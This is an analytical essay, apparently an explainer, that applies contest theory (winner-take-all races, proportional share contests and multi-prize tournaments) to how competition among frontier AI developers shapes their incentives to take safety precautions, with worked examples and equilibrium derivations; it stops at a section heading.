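# Proportional-payoff contests and the safety incentives of competing for market share in AI

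## Three payoff rules for competing AI developers

In economics, a contest is a rivalry in which each party spends resources to win a reward and does not get them back if it loses. Examples include lawsuits, lobbying, election campaigns and bids to host the Olympic Games. Corchón's *The theory of contests* analyses all of these using the same parts: the contestants, a prize, the effort x that each contestant chooses, the cost of that effort, and a contest success function. Effort covers whatever a contestant spends to improve its position. The contest success function is the formula that turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's chance of winning or share of the prize.

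Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are in a contest in this sense. They spend money, staff time and compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) on making their models more capable, and a company does not get the money back if its model turns out second-rate.

Competition affects safety because precautions, meaning testing, delay, restriction or research that lowers the chance or size of an accident, draw on the same resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that divide one stock of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any real laboratory. In the scenario, three equally advanced laboratories each put half their compute into capability research and take 18 months to get from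 AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. A laboratory that cut its capability research share to a quarter would need 22.1 months. If its rivals carried on as before, its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from one in three to about 27 percent under Gan's formula.

How large that penalty is depends on the payoff rule, meaning the way each contestant's reward follows from its position relative to the others.

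### One market under three rules

In a winner-take-all race, the first or best contestant receives the whole reward. A multi-prize tournament has fixed prizes for first, second and later places. In a share contest, also called a proportional-prize contest, the contestants divide the reward in proportion to their performance.

Suppose three developers compete for a market worth 100, and their models score 50, 30 and 20 on an index of capability. In a winner-take-all race, they earn 100, 0 and 0. In a tournament with prizes of 60, 30 and 10, they earn those amounts, and would earn the same if their scores were 50, 49 and 48. In a share contest, they earn 50, 30 and 20.

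Suppose the leader takes a precaution that reduces its capability by 10 percent, so that it scores 45. It is still ahead. The three scores now add up to 95, and the leader's 45 is 47.4 percent of that total.

| Payoff rule | Earnings at 50, 30, 20 | Earnings at 45, 30, 20 (rounded) | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all race | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Multi-prize tournament | 60 / 30 / 10 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 0 |
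| Share contest | 50 / 30 / 20 | 47.4 / 31.6 / 21.1 | 2.6 |

In this market, the precaution lowers the leader's payoff only under the share rule, contrary to what one might expect from the claim that sharing a market makes room for care. This result depends on the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. If the rivals scored 46 and 4 instead of 30 and 20, the same 10 percent cut would drop the leader to second place. It would lose all 100 in the winner-take-all race and 30 in the tournament, but its payoff in the share contest would again fall to 47.4, because the rivals' scores still add up to 50. When only rank counts, a precaution doesn't affect a developer's payoff until it lowers the developer's rank, and then the payoff falls by the full difference between the two prizes. Under the share rule, any precaution lowers the payoff, but a small one never lowers it by much.

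If all three developers cut capability by 10 percent, to 45, 27 and 18, the shares go back to 50, 30 and 20, so nobody loses market share. A developer might therefore welcome a common slowdown while refusing to slow down alone. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with such an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement."

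The share contest is really a family of rules. The usual formula, which Corchón credits to the economist Gordon Tullock, gives contestant i the share

$$s_i = \frac{x_i^{\,r}}{x_1^{\,r} + x_2^{\,r} + \dots + x_n^{\,r}}$$

where r measures decisiveness, that is, how strongly a small lead raises a contestant's share. The example above puts capability in the place of x and sets r at 1. With r at 2 the same three developers would take 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5, and the leader's 10 percent cut would cost it 4.9 instead of 2.6. With r at 10 the leader would take 99.4, which is a winner-take-all race in all but name. With r at zero everyone gets an equal share whatever they do. A second version, the logit formula, replaces $x_i^{\,r}$ with $e^{\gamma x_i}$, so that only the differences between rivals matter and the sensitivity γ plays the part of r. Gan uses the logit form, with arrival dates in place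 of effort. In his calibration a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, which leaves a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals with a 55 percent chance of the prize.

### Patent races

The winner-take-all race came into economics largely through work on patents. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, identical firms each invest once and finish at a random date, which tends to be earlier the more they invest. The first to finish takes the whole prize. Loury found that as rivals join, each firm spends less, yet the innovation arrives sooner because more firms are trying. He also found that, for any given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society, because part of its gain is only a prize taken from another firm.

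Loury's prize goes to a single firm, but a firm that trims its spending slightly loses only a little of its chance of winning. Its chance of finishing first equals its own rate of progress divided by the sum of all firms' rates, which is the same as the share formula. For this reason, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, distinguish two kinds of winner-take-all contest, one that the best performer always wins and a lottery in which the chance of winning is proportional to performance, and compare both with the proportional prize. In the working-paper version, Sheremeta, Masters and Cason (2012) report that the lottery and the proportional prize have the same equilibrium (a set of choices from which no contestant gains by changing its own choice alone), although participants in their laboratory spent more in the lottery. The equilibria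 match for contestants who care only about their average payoff. For them, a small delay is no more damaging in a sufficiently uncertain race than in a contest for market share.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, looked beyond how much firms spend to how fast they work, how many laboratories take part and how much risk they accept. They found that competition in research can push innovation past the socially best level, and that a market may settle on "excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking." Risk here means the chance that a research project fails to deliver, so insufficient risk-taking should not reassure a reader worried about AI accidents.

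"Risk" has two meanings in this field. Accident risk is the probability that a developer's system causes serious harm. Uncertainty about capability is the spread of possible results from the next model. A developer that uses an untried method for its next training run might get a capability score of 70 or 30 where the familiar method would have given 50, and this need not endanger anyone outside the company. Another developer might know exactly how capable its model will be and still release it without checking whether it helps people make weapons.

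Gan models accident risk separately from the contest formula, which determines who wins the prize. The risk is a monthly rate of catastrophe, and a catastrophe wipes out every laboratory's stake, wherever it starts. Fudenberg and Koh likewise separate out the risk of a disaster that permanently ends all firms' profits, and its rate depends on the most advanced technology anyone has built. A shared hazard gives each developer a reason to be careful, but a diluted one. With three equally advanced laboratories, each takes into account only a third of the danger that the industry adds by speeding up.

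### Rent seeking

The subject also grew out of the study of rent seeking, which is spending to capture an existing gain, such as a monopoly licence, rather than to produce something new. Much of the early literature assumed that rivals would together spend as much as the prize was worth. Tullock argued in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2001) that this "is not necessarily true," because the average cost of competing can differ from the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of effort.

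*Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) explains Tullock's arithmetic with a lottery between two ticket buyers, Alan and Bob. Suppose the prize is 100, tickets cost 1 each, and Bob holds 25. Alan's twenty-fifth ticket raises his chance of winning from 49 to 50 percent, so it is worth about 1.02 to him. A twenty-sixth would be worth about 0.98, less than its price, so he stops at 25. If Bob reasons the same way, they spend 50 in total. Rent dissipation, the fraction of the prize's value that contestants together spend competing for it, is therefore one half.

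Corchón notes that the formula for each contestant's chance of winning can also be read as the fraction of the prize they receive. Under this interpretation, it describes companies dividing a market. Fudenberg and Koh use this interpretation in their paper on AI development, where the leading example is a logit share contest, which they trace to Tullock.

### The case for market share, and the case against

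Early work on AI competition leaned towards the winner-take-all rule. A much-cited 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman shows how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons to be safe. If developers in fact compete for shares of a growing market, there is a more hopeful argument, and it has four premises:

1. An AI developer's revenue rises smoothly with its capability relative to its rivals.
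2. Smooth payoffs make a small loss of capability cheap.
3. Developers therefore take more precautions than they would in a winner-take-all race.
4. No decisive prize, meaning a large reward that goes to one developer only, is large enough to override this incentive.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about customers, and it depends on steepness as well as smoothness, since a share contest with r = 10 is smooth but leaves second place with almost nothing. Premise 2 holds when compared with a close race but fails when compared with a secure lead, as the 50/30/20 market shows. Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2 alone, because a precaution may require little sacrifice and still not be worthwhile to a developer that bears only part of the harm it prevents. The smoothness that reduces the loss from a small step back also rewards every small step forward. For premise 4, the decisive prize is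 usually taken to be a lasting lead from the first system able to automate AI research. A company that believed such a lead was within reach could earn an ordinary market share today and still behave as if it were in a winner-take-all race.

The opposite view is that competition for market share also penalizes caution. Unlike a patent race, which ends when somebody wins the patent, this competition has no end, because the next improvement always takes some customers from a rival. Gan reports this objection from people in the industry, who say a laboratory that slows its capability research may lose commercial leadership.

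Fudenberg and Koh formalize this view. Two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop, and each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. In their share-contest example, when the firms are level, a firm's profit grows with its own technology at the proportional rate β + γ/2, where β is the gain from enlarging the prize and γ is the sensitivity of market share to a lead. A firm that treats its rival as standing still keeps advancing as long as this rate exceeds the rate at which disaster threatens. One of their charts sets β at 0.3 and uses a disaster rate that starts at 0.2 and grows as the technology advances. With these values, firms that split the market evenly whatever they do (γ = 0) stop at a technology level of about 1.0. The ceiling on how far they may go rises to about 3.5 when γ is 1 and about 5.5 when γ is 3.

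Those ceilings exist because each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and because the danger keeps growing. If the disaster rate is constant and lower than β + γ/2, the formula gives no ceiling. Competition can also go on forever, which Fudenberg and Koh call "perpetual racing," if a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a long delay. A firm that stopped would then lose ground until its rival noticed, and would still be exposed to the disaster in the meantime. It can therefore be rational for neither firm ever to stop, in which case disaster happens with probability one. If detection is fast enough, and payoffs far into the future meet a further condition, the firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium.

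## How effort is determined when payoffs are proportional

How much a developer should spend in a share contest depends on what its rivals spend. Suppose n developers compete for a market worth V, and developer i spends $x_i$. Under Tullock's ratio formula its payoff is

$$\pi_i = V\,\frac{x_i^{\,r}}{x_1^{\,r} + x_2^{\,r} + \dots + x_n^{\,r}} - x_i$$

The first term is the developer's revenue and the second is its effort, measured in money.

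### Deriving the equilibrium

Write $s_i$ for developer i's share and hold the rivals' spending fixed. Differentiating the share with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{r\,s_i(1-s_i)}{x_i}$$

If a developer with market share s increases its effort by 1 percent, its share rises by about r(1 − s) percent. When r is 1 and the developer holds a third of the market, its share rises by two thirds of 1 percent, from 33.3 to about 33.6 percent of the market.

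A developer keeps adding effort as long as the next dollar brings in more than a dollar of revenue. It stops when V times the expression above equals 1, which rearranges to

$$x_i = r\,V\,s_i(1-s_i)$$

If the developers are identical and all choose the same effort, each has a share of 1/n. Substituting that gives

$$x = \frac{r(n-1)}{n^2}V, \qquad nx = \frac{r(n-1)}{n}V, \qquad \pi = \frac{V}{n} - \frac{r(n-1)}{n^2}V$$

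for effort per developer, total effort and profit per developer. With V at 100:

| Developers | Decisiveness r | Effort each | Total effort | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 100 | 0 |

As developers join, each spends less but together they spend more, and with r at 1 the total approaches the full value of the market. Total effort is also proportional to r. Three developers spend three times as much with r at 1.5 as with r at 0.5, and at 1.5 their spending equals the full value of the market, leaving them no profit. Accident risk depends on the shared hazard as well as on effort.

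If the three developers in the second row all halved their effort, their shares would not change, and each would keep 22.2 instead of 11.1.

### What happens when one developer spends less

A developer that cuts its effort cannot count on the others to follow. In *A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games*, Perez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992) worked out all the equilibria in which contestants choose fixed amounts, and stressed the shape of the reaction curve, which shows a contestant's best effort for each level of spending by its rivals. With r at 1, the best reply to rivals who together spend Y is $\sqrt{VY} - Y$, which rises until Y reaches a quarter of V and then falls.

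Two equal developers are at the top of this curve, where it is flat. If one cuts its effort from 25 to 16, the other's best reply falls only from 25 to 24. With three equal developers, each faces a combined rival effort of 44.4, where the curve slopes down. If one of them halves its effort from 22.2 to 11.1, the other two do best by raising theirs to about 24.1 each. Total effort falls from 66.7 to 59.4, so the rivals undo about a third of the cut.

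That calculation leaves out accidents. Gan models laboratories that share the risk of a catastrophe and finds that when one adopts the pace that is best for the whole industry, its rivals also slow down, but not all the way to that pace.

### When decisiveness is high

The equilibrium in the table exists only if r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two developers, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five. Above that limit, the profit formula gives a negative result. With three developers and r at 2, each would spend 44.4 to earn 33.3 under the formula, so any of them would do better to spend nothing. All three spending nothing isn't an equilibrium either, because one of them could then take the whole market by spending a dollar.

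When r is 1.7, a market worth 100 can support two developers who each spend 42.5 and make a profit of 7.5, while a third does best to stay out. So a market may have no room for a third company even if revenue is divided smoothly.

The other possibility is that contestants randomize their effort over a range so that rivals cannot predict it. The extreme case is the all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. The ratio formula approaches this case as r goes to infinity.

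Suppose two equal bidders compete for a prize of 100, and the rival's bid is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100. A bid of 30 then wins 30 percent of the time, so it earns 30 on average and costs 30. Every other bid in this range also breaks even on average, so a bidder has no reason to prefer one to another and may as well randomize in the same way as the rival. Each then bids 50 on average, and together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize.

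Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) proved in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that with two or more equal bidders, the expected bids in every equilibrium add up to the value of the prize, and each bidder's expected payoff is zero. With three or more bidders there are infinitely many equilibria, including one in which only two bidders compete and the rest bid zero.

*The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* shows that once r exceeds n/(n − 1), contestants may together spend more than the prize is worth in a particular contest, although their expected total spending never exceeds its value. In the two-bidder example, total spending exceeds the prize half the time.

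Decisiveness therefore affects spending a great deal up to a point and very little beyond it. If three developers all stay in the contest, raising r from 0.5 to 1.5 triples their spending, while raising it from 1.5 to infinity adds nothing on average.

### A share of the market or a ticket for all of it

It is tempting to credit this restraint at low r to the fact that developers share the market. The credit belongs to r. To see this, take a lottery in which one developer wins the entire market, and let the same ratio formula give each one's chance of winning, $p_i$. The winner ends up with V − $x_i$ and a loser with −$x_i$, so the expected payoff is

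$$p_i(V - x_i) + (1-p_i)(-x_i) = p_iV - x_i$$

In the share contest, developer $i$ receives $s_iV - x_i$ for certain. Since $p_i$ and $s_i$ come from the same formula, this equals its average payoff in the winner-take-all contest for every combination of efforts. A developer that cares only about its average payoff therefore has the same best reply in both contests, and the equilibria are identical. With three developers and $r = 1$, each spends 22.2 in either contest. Each then earns 11.1 in the share contest, while in the winner-take-all contest one earns 77.8 and the other two lose 22.2 each.

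In the model of Cason and colleagues, two contestants compete for a prize of 100, performance is effort times a random factor, and effort e costs e²/100. When the random factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the equilibrium effort is 34.6 in both the lottery and the share contest. If the best performer always wins, it is 70.7, so the large difference in predicted effort is between two winner-take-all contests, this one and the lottery.

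One might object that real races go to the best product and not to a ticket drawn from an urn. But a best-product race can behave exactly like the urn. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, a survey of the formulas economists use, describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which firms pay for independent research trials and the firm with the best single result takes everything. Suppose three laboratories run 50, 30 and 20 trials. Each of the 100 trials is equally likely to produce the best result, so the laboratories' chances are 50, 30 and 20 percent, which is the ratio formula with r at 1. (In Baye and Hoppe's version the prize also grows with the total number of trials, because more trials turn up a better best idea.)

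The survey describes r as a measure of noise. It is low when luck plays a large part in the outcome, so that extra effort does little for a contestant's chances, and high when the outcome reliably tracks effort. A sufficiently unpredictable winner-take-all race can therefore induce less effort than a market in which revenue shares respond sharply to differences in quality.

The proof assumes that contestants are indifferent to risk in their income. If they dislike risk, they spend more in the share contest than in the lottery. Suppose two contestants would each accept a sure 28 in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing, and their attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are (the standard exponential utility function). The share contest involves no gamble, so each still spends 25. In the lottery each spends only about 19, because the risk makes a ticket worth less to them. Sharing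 the prize leaves them much better off even though they compete harder for it, since the share contest is worth 25 to each of them after spending and the lottery only about 9. In laboratory experiments, however, people tend to spend more in the lottery.

So a proportional payoff rule lowers equilibrium spending if it comes with a lower r. If r stays the same, the rule makes income less risky but doesn't change the effort of risk-neutral contestants, and in the example above it raises the effort of risk-averse ones.

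### Proportional leads and absolute leads

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected to the ratio formula on the ground that it makes surrender and peace impossible. Whoever spends nothing against an opponent who spends anything gets nothing. Yet countries do sometimes give up a struggle and keep part of what they had. He proposed the logit formula as the alternative. For two contestants, the first one's share is

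$$s_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(x_2 - x_1)}}$$

where γ is again the sensitivity to a lead.

If two developers' efforts are 50 and 40, the ratio formula with r at 1 gives the leader a 55.6 percent share, and the logit formula with γ at 0.04 gives it 59.9 percent. If both efforts double to 100 and 80, the ratio formula still gives 55.6 percent because the leader is still 25 percent ahead, but the logit share rises to 69 percent because the gap has grown from 10 to 20. If the efforts are 100 and 90 instead, the gap is 10 again, so the logit share is 59.9 percent, while the ratio share falls to 52.6 percent.

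The formulas also differ in how much each contestant gains from a little more effort. Under the ratio formula with r at 1, a contestant that spends 20 against a rival's 80 gains four times as much share from another dollar as the rival does. Under the logit formula, both gain the same share from another dollar, and that gain is greatest when they spend equal amounts.

In the logit form, the extra share from one more unit of effort is γs(1 − s), which depends on the contestant's share but not on the level of effort. If each unit of effort costs one dollar, two contestants with equal effort each gain γV/4 from spending another dollar, whether it is their first or their hundredth. When γV/4 is 1 or less, neither spends anything. In Hirshleifer's example, V is 100 and γ is 0.04, so γV/4 is exactly 1 and the contestants keep 50 each. When γV/4 is above 1, each wants to spend slightly more than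 the other until the cost is so high that giving up is better, so they cannot settle on fixed amounts. Jia and colleagues say economists have used the logit form less than the ratio form because it often lacks a settled equilibrium.

If contestants are unequal enough, they can settle into an outcome where the weaker one spends nothing. In Hirshleifer's second example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends 65.8, the second spends nothing, and they divide the prize 93.3 to 6.7 percent, which leaves the second side a profit of 6.7. Under the ratio formula with r at 1, they would spend 64 and 16, and the weaker side's profit would be 4. Spending nothing is more profitable for the weaker side when it still keeps a share of the prize.

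Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground with full information, and the logit form suited struggles where the loser has a refuge, information is poor and the victor is tired. A company with existing contracts and loyal customers has something like a refuge, because it would probably keep some revenue for a while after it stopped improving its product.

For AI, the choice between the formulas depends partly on whether x measures capability or spending. Jia and colleagues note that the formulas are the same up to a logarithm. Suppose each doubling of a developer's spending adds 7 points to its model's capability score, and customers' choices follow the logit formula in those scores with γ = 0.1. Seven more points multiply the developer's odds against a rival by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2. Doubling its spending therefore about doubles its odds, as in the ratio formula with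 r = 1, so a logit fitted to capability scores and a ratio formula fitted to budgets could describe the same market.

The values of γ and r in models of AI competition also need care because they may be inferred by assuming that laboratories race rationally. Gan derives his logit sensitivity, 0.075 per month of lead, this way. In his scenario, laboratories race even though one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the diluted incentive to be careful can account for forgoing only 0.0075 of that reduction, so Gan sets the sensitivity at the value that makes the contest account for the rest. The result indicates how decisive the contest must be for the assumed racing to be rational, and a reader who doubts that laboratories race rationally has no reason to accept it as an estimate.

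### Why these two formulas

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, showed which general properties single out the commonly used formulas for rewarding effort. The contestants' chances of winning, or their shares of the prize, must add up to one. A contestant's share must rise with its own effort and fall when a rival tries harder. If two contestants swapped efforts, they must also swap shares. If some contestants drop out, the rest must divide the prize by the same rule, and their relative shares must not depend on anything the absent ones do.

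The last property, independence from irrelevant alternatives, is the key one. Together with the others, it implies that the share equals f(x) divided by the sum of everyone's f(x), for some increasing function f. If shares must also stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number, f gives the ratio formula. If they must instead stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's effort, f gives the logit.

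The independence assumption implies that if three developers hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market and the smallest closes, its customers split 5 to 3 between the other two, leaving them with 62.5 and 37.5 percent. That prediction would be wrong if the smallest developer sold cheap models to customers who care mainly about price and only one of the others had a cheap model. The anonymity assumption fails when a company's brand, or its control of software people already use, attracts customers that its model alone would not. Jia and colleagues handle this by giving each contestant a weight, so that equal efforts can lead to unequal shares.

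### Rising costs and unequal rivals

So far each unit of effort has cost the same. If further units cost more and more, write c(x) for the cost of effort x. A contestant now stops when the marginal cost, multiplied by effort, equals what its effort was before:

$$x\,c'(x) = \frac{r(n-1)}{n^2}V$$

With two contestants, V = 100, r = 1 and the cost x²/100 that Cason and colleagues use, but without their random factor, the right-hand side is 25. Each contestant's effort is therefore 35.4, which costs 12.5. Together they spend 25, compared with 50 if marginal costs were constant.

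When cost is the square of effort, a contestant that doubles its budget gets only 1.41 times the effort, so its share responds to budgets as if r were one half instead of one. Developers may therefore spend moderately even in a market where customers are very sensitive to capability, if capability is expensive to extend. Rising marginal costs also give the logit contest a stable equilibrium in many cases where it has none under linear costs, because the next unit of effort eventually costs more than it brings in.

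Spending also falls when developers are unequal. Suppose one of two developers has a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 1, perhaps because the first has better engineers, with r still at 1 and costs constant. The rule $x_i = rVs_i(1-s_i)$ still holds, and with two developers s(1 − s) is the same for both, so each spends 18.75. They hold 75 and 25 percent of the market. Total spending is 37.5, down from 50 when they were equal, because the leader needs to spend less against a weak rival and the rival gets less for each dollar.

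The same thing happens in the all-pay auction, where Baye and colleagues treat a difference in ability as a difference in what the prize is worth to each side. If it is worth 100 to one bidder and 80 to the other, the stronger bids 40 on average and expects a profit of 20. The weaker bids nothing a fifth of the time, averages 32 with those times included, and expects no profit. Together they bid 72 on average. In a share contest with r = 1, the same two would spend 44.4 in total, and the weaker would make a profit of 15.8.

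That second-place profit is a large part of the appeal of competing for market share, but a third-place developer is not guaranteed a profit. Suppose there are two equal leaders and a third developer that has to pay 1.5 times as much for the same effort, again with r at 1 and V at 100. The third developer gets 14.3 percent of the market, spends 12.2 and makes a profit of about 2. If its costs are twice the leaders', the leaders spend 25 each, as they would without it, and it has no reason to enter because its first dollar of spending would bring in exactly one dollar of revenue.

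## Tournaments with several prizes

A multi-prize tournament rewards second and third place, as a share contest does, but a developer's payoff changes in steps.

### Payoffs near a rank boundary

Suppose the prizes are again 60, 30 and 10, and a developer's two rivals score 46 and 30 on the capability index. The table gives the developer's payoff at five possible scores, with r = 1 in the share contest.

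| Developer's score | Tournament payoff | Share-contest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 39.7 |
| 47 | 60 | 38.2 |
| 45 | 30 | 37.2 |
| 31 | 30 | 29.0 |
| 29 | 10 | 27.6 |

A drop from 47 to 45 halves the developer's tournament payoff, while a drop from 45 to 31 does not change it. In the share contest, the same two drops reduce its payoff by 1.0 and 8.2, roughly in proportion to their size.

A rank boundary also affects the developer just below it. With 45 points, that developer would double its payoff by gaining two more, so it has a strong reason to skip a precaution if doing so would gain it those points. A tournament puts most of its pressure on developers with nearly equal scores, and very little on those with a clear gap above and below them.

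### How the prize gap and luck set effort

The table assumes that scores are certain, but a developer doesn't know exactly how its next model will perform. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, included this uncertainty in a theory of pay inside companies, in which vice-presidents compete for the president's salary. Two contestants each choose a level of effort x, and each one's performance is x plus luck. The better performer receives $W_1$ and the other $W_2$, whatever the margin.

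An extra unit of effort matters only if it turns a defeat into a win. Its value is therefore the gap between the prizes multiplied by the chance that the contest is close enough for one unit to decide it. With equal contestants, each one's effort in equilibrium satisfies

$$c'(x) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

where c′(x) is the cost of the last unit of effort and g(0) is the probability density of a tie. If each contestant's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g(0) is $1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$. Raising both prizes by the same amount makes entry more attractive but doesn't change effort.

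Suppose the prizes are 80 and 20 and effort x costs x²/100. Each contestant's effort is 42.3 when σ is 20. It falls to 21.2 when σ is 40, because luck decides more of the outcomes. When σ is 10, the formula gives an effort of 84.6, which would cost 71.6, more than the average prize of 50. A contestant would do better to make no effort and collect the 20, so there is no equilibrium in fixed efforts. Lazear and Rosen concluded that such contests are feasible "only when chance is a significant factor."

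Luck also smooths the steps between prizes. With σ at 2, giving up one point of performance lowers expected prize money by about 8 for a contestant level with its rival, and by practically nothing for one 30 points ahead. With σ at 20, the losses are 0.85 and 0.48. A tournament between developers whose training runs are hard to predict therefore resembles a share contest, in that a small loss of capability carries a moderate penalty over a wide range of positions.

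More luck usually means less effort, but Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, found that variance is in general the wrong way to measure luck. Suppose the difference between two contestants' luck has a standard deviation of 40 nine times out of ten and 200 the tenth time. Its overall standard deviation is 74, compared with 57 in the example with σ at 40. Yet effort is 27.5 instead of 21.2, because close finishes are more common. Occasional huge breakthroughs therefore need not reduce effort in an otherwise close race.

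Paying by rank doesn't inherently give a stronger incentive than paying by amount, either. If an employer pays 1 for each unit of output, workers add effort until the effort for the last unit costs them 1. Lazear and Rosen showed that a tournament with the right prize gap produces the same effort. With σ at 20, that gap is 70.9.

### Whether to give one prize or several

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between the first and second competitors in a contest, and proposed a ratio of 3 to 1. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, studied this question for an organizer who wants to maximize total effort. In their model, each contestant knows its own ability but not its rivals', and the ranking follows effort exactly. The winner should receive the whole sum if each unit of effort costs the same as the last (linear costs) or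 less (concave costs). If each unit costs more than the last (convex costs), several prizes may produce more total effort.

One of Moldovanu and Sela's examples has three contestants with linear costs. A unit of effort costs each of them somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. Their formulas give the following efforts for a prize fund of 100.

| Contestant's cost per unit | Effort with one prize of 100 | Effort with two prizes of 50 |
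|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the ablest) | 154.5 | 61.4 |
| 0.75 | 30.1 | 42.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Average over all abilities | 45.5 | 38.6 |

The second prize gives middling and weak contestants something they can hope to win, so they try harder. The strongest contestant tries less hard because it is nearly certain of 50 anyway. With linear costs, the strongest contestant's drop in effort always outweighs the others' increase.

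Convex costs change the balance because the ablest contestant's last units of effort cost the most, so it cuts its effort less when part of the prize money moves to second place. Moldovanu and Sela find that if cost rises with the square of effort, the best split between first and second prize is about 63 to 37. By their formulas, this raises average effort by only about 4 percent over a single prize.

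In this literature, the "best" prizes are usually those that produce the most effort, which is not what someone worried about an AI race wants. Moldovanu and Sela point out that an organizer who wants less effort, such as a government that wants lobbyists to waste less money, should award two equal prizes if costs are linear. In the example above, two equal prizes lower effort by 15 percent.

The result for linear costs depends on contestants being unsure of one another's abilities. When identical contestants know everything about each other, how the prizes are divided doesn't affect their average effort, provided last place gets nothing. Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, connected the two cases by letting abilities take a limited number of values. They proved that with any uncertainty about ability, a single prize draws the most effort under linear and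 concave costs. Moving money from a low prize to a middle one doesn't reliably raise effort. With two ability levels and linear costs, it raises effort if able contestants are common enough and lowers it if weak ones are.

### A second prize and a dominant leader

Weak contestants may give up when one rival is far ahead. Szymanski and Valletti (2004), in *Incentive effects of second prizes*, studied a contest among three contestants in which one is very strong and chance affects who wins. They showed that a second prize can maximize every contestant's effort, including the strong one's.

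Suppose one strong developer pays 0.1 per unit of effort and two weak developers each pay 1. A lottery with chances proportional to effort decides who gets first prize, and a second lottery between the remaining two decides who gets second prize. With a single prize of 100, the strong developer's effort is 86.2 and each weak developer's is 4.5. With prizes of 90 and 10, the strong developer's effort rises to 96.4 and each weak developer's to 7.6.

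The weak developers try harder because the leader usually wins the first prize and leaves them to compete for the second. The leader's best reply is to spend more too, because its rivals still spend little compared with it. Among three equal developers, the same 90/10 split would lower each one's effort from 22.2 to 20.6. Rewarding second place can therefore increase effort when there is a dominant leader and reduce it among equals.

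### When more unequal prizes lower effort

Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proved that when contestants are identical and have convex costs, making prizes more unequal, adding contestants or scaling up the whole competition always discourages effort.

Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023) explain why in *Choosing Your Own Luck*. These contests are all-pay auctions with one or more prizes, so each contestant's expected profit is again zero. Its average cost of effort must therefore equal its average winnings, which are the prize fund divided by the number of contestants, however the fund is split. More unequal prizes encourage contestants to try either very hard or hardly at all. When costs are convex, very high effort is disproportionately costly, so the same average cost produces less effort on average.

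With three contestants, a fund of 100 and effort x that costs x²/100, each contestant's effort must cost 33.3 on average. With one prize of 100, each contestant is equally likely to choose any effort from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. With two prizes of 50, efforts range from 0 to 70.7 and average 55.5. If costs were linear, average effort would be the same under both schemes.

Adding contestants for the single prize lowers average effort per contestant from 66.7 with two to 50 with three and 40 with four. But total effort rises from 133 to 150 to 160, so in this example "discourages" describes the effect on individual effort, not total effort.

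The argument holds only if contestants are identical and know each other's costs, those costs are convex, and rankings depend on effort alone. It fails if contestants can also choose how risky their performance is. Kim and colleagues show that, with convex costs, contestants then choose the same effort however the prizes are divided. In this example, that would be an effort of 40.8.

### Splitting the prize in the laboratory

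Sheremeta (2009), in *Contest Design*, compared four ways of awarding the same prize money by lottery. For four contestants and a fund of 100, the theory behind the experiment predicts a total effort of 75 with a single prize, 66.7 with two prizes in Galton's ratio of 3 to 1, 58.3 with two equal prizes, and 50 when the contestants are split into two halves that compete separately for half the money each.

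The single prize drew the most effort, unequal prizes drew more than equal ones, and one joint contest drew more than two small ones. In all four designs, participants overbid, spending more than the equilibrium for money-maximizing players. The theory therefore predicted the ranking of the designs better than the amounts of effort. Because effort in this experiment had linear costs, the results don't test the claim that several prizes do better when costs are convex.

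Participants in an experiment by Freeman and Gelber (2010) solved more mazes when there were several different prizes than when there was one. Solving mazes takes real effort, which probably gets harder as people tire. Lynch and Zax (2000) found that runners in American road races were faster when the prizes were more widely spread, but the effect vanished after controlling for the runners' ability. Bigger prize gaps had attracted faster runners rather than making the same runners faster. A large first prize in AI might similarly have more effect on which developers enter than on how hard each one works.

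### Whether rewards in AI go by rank

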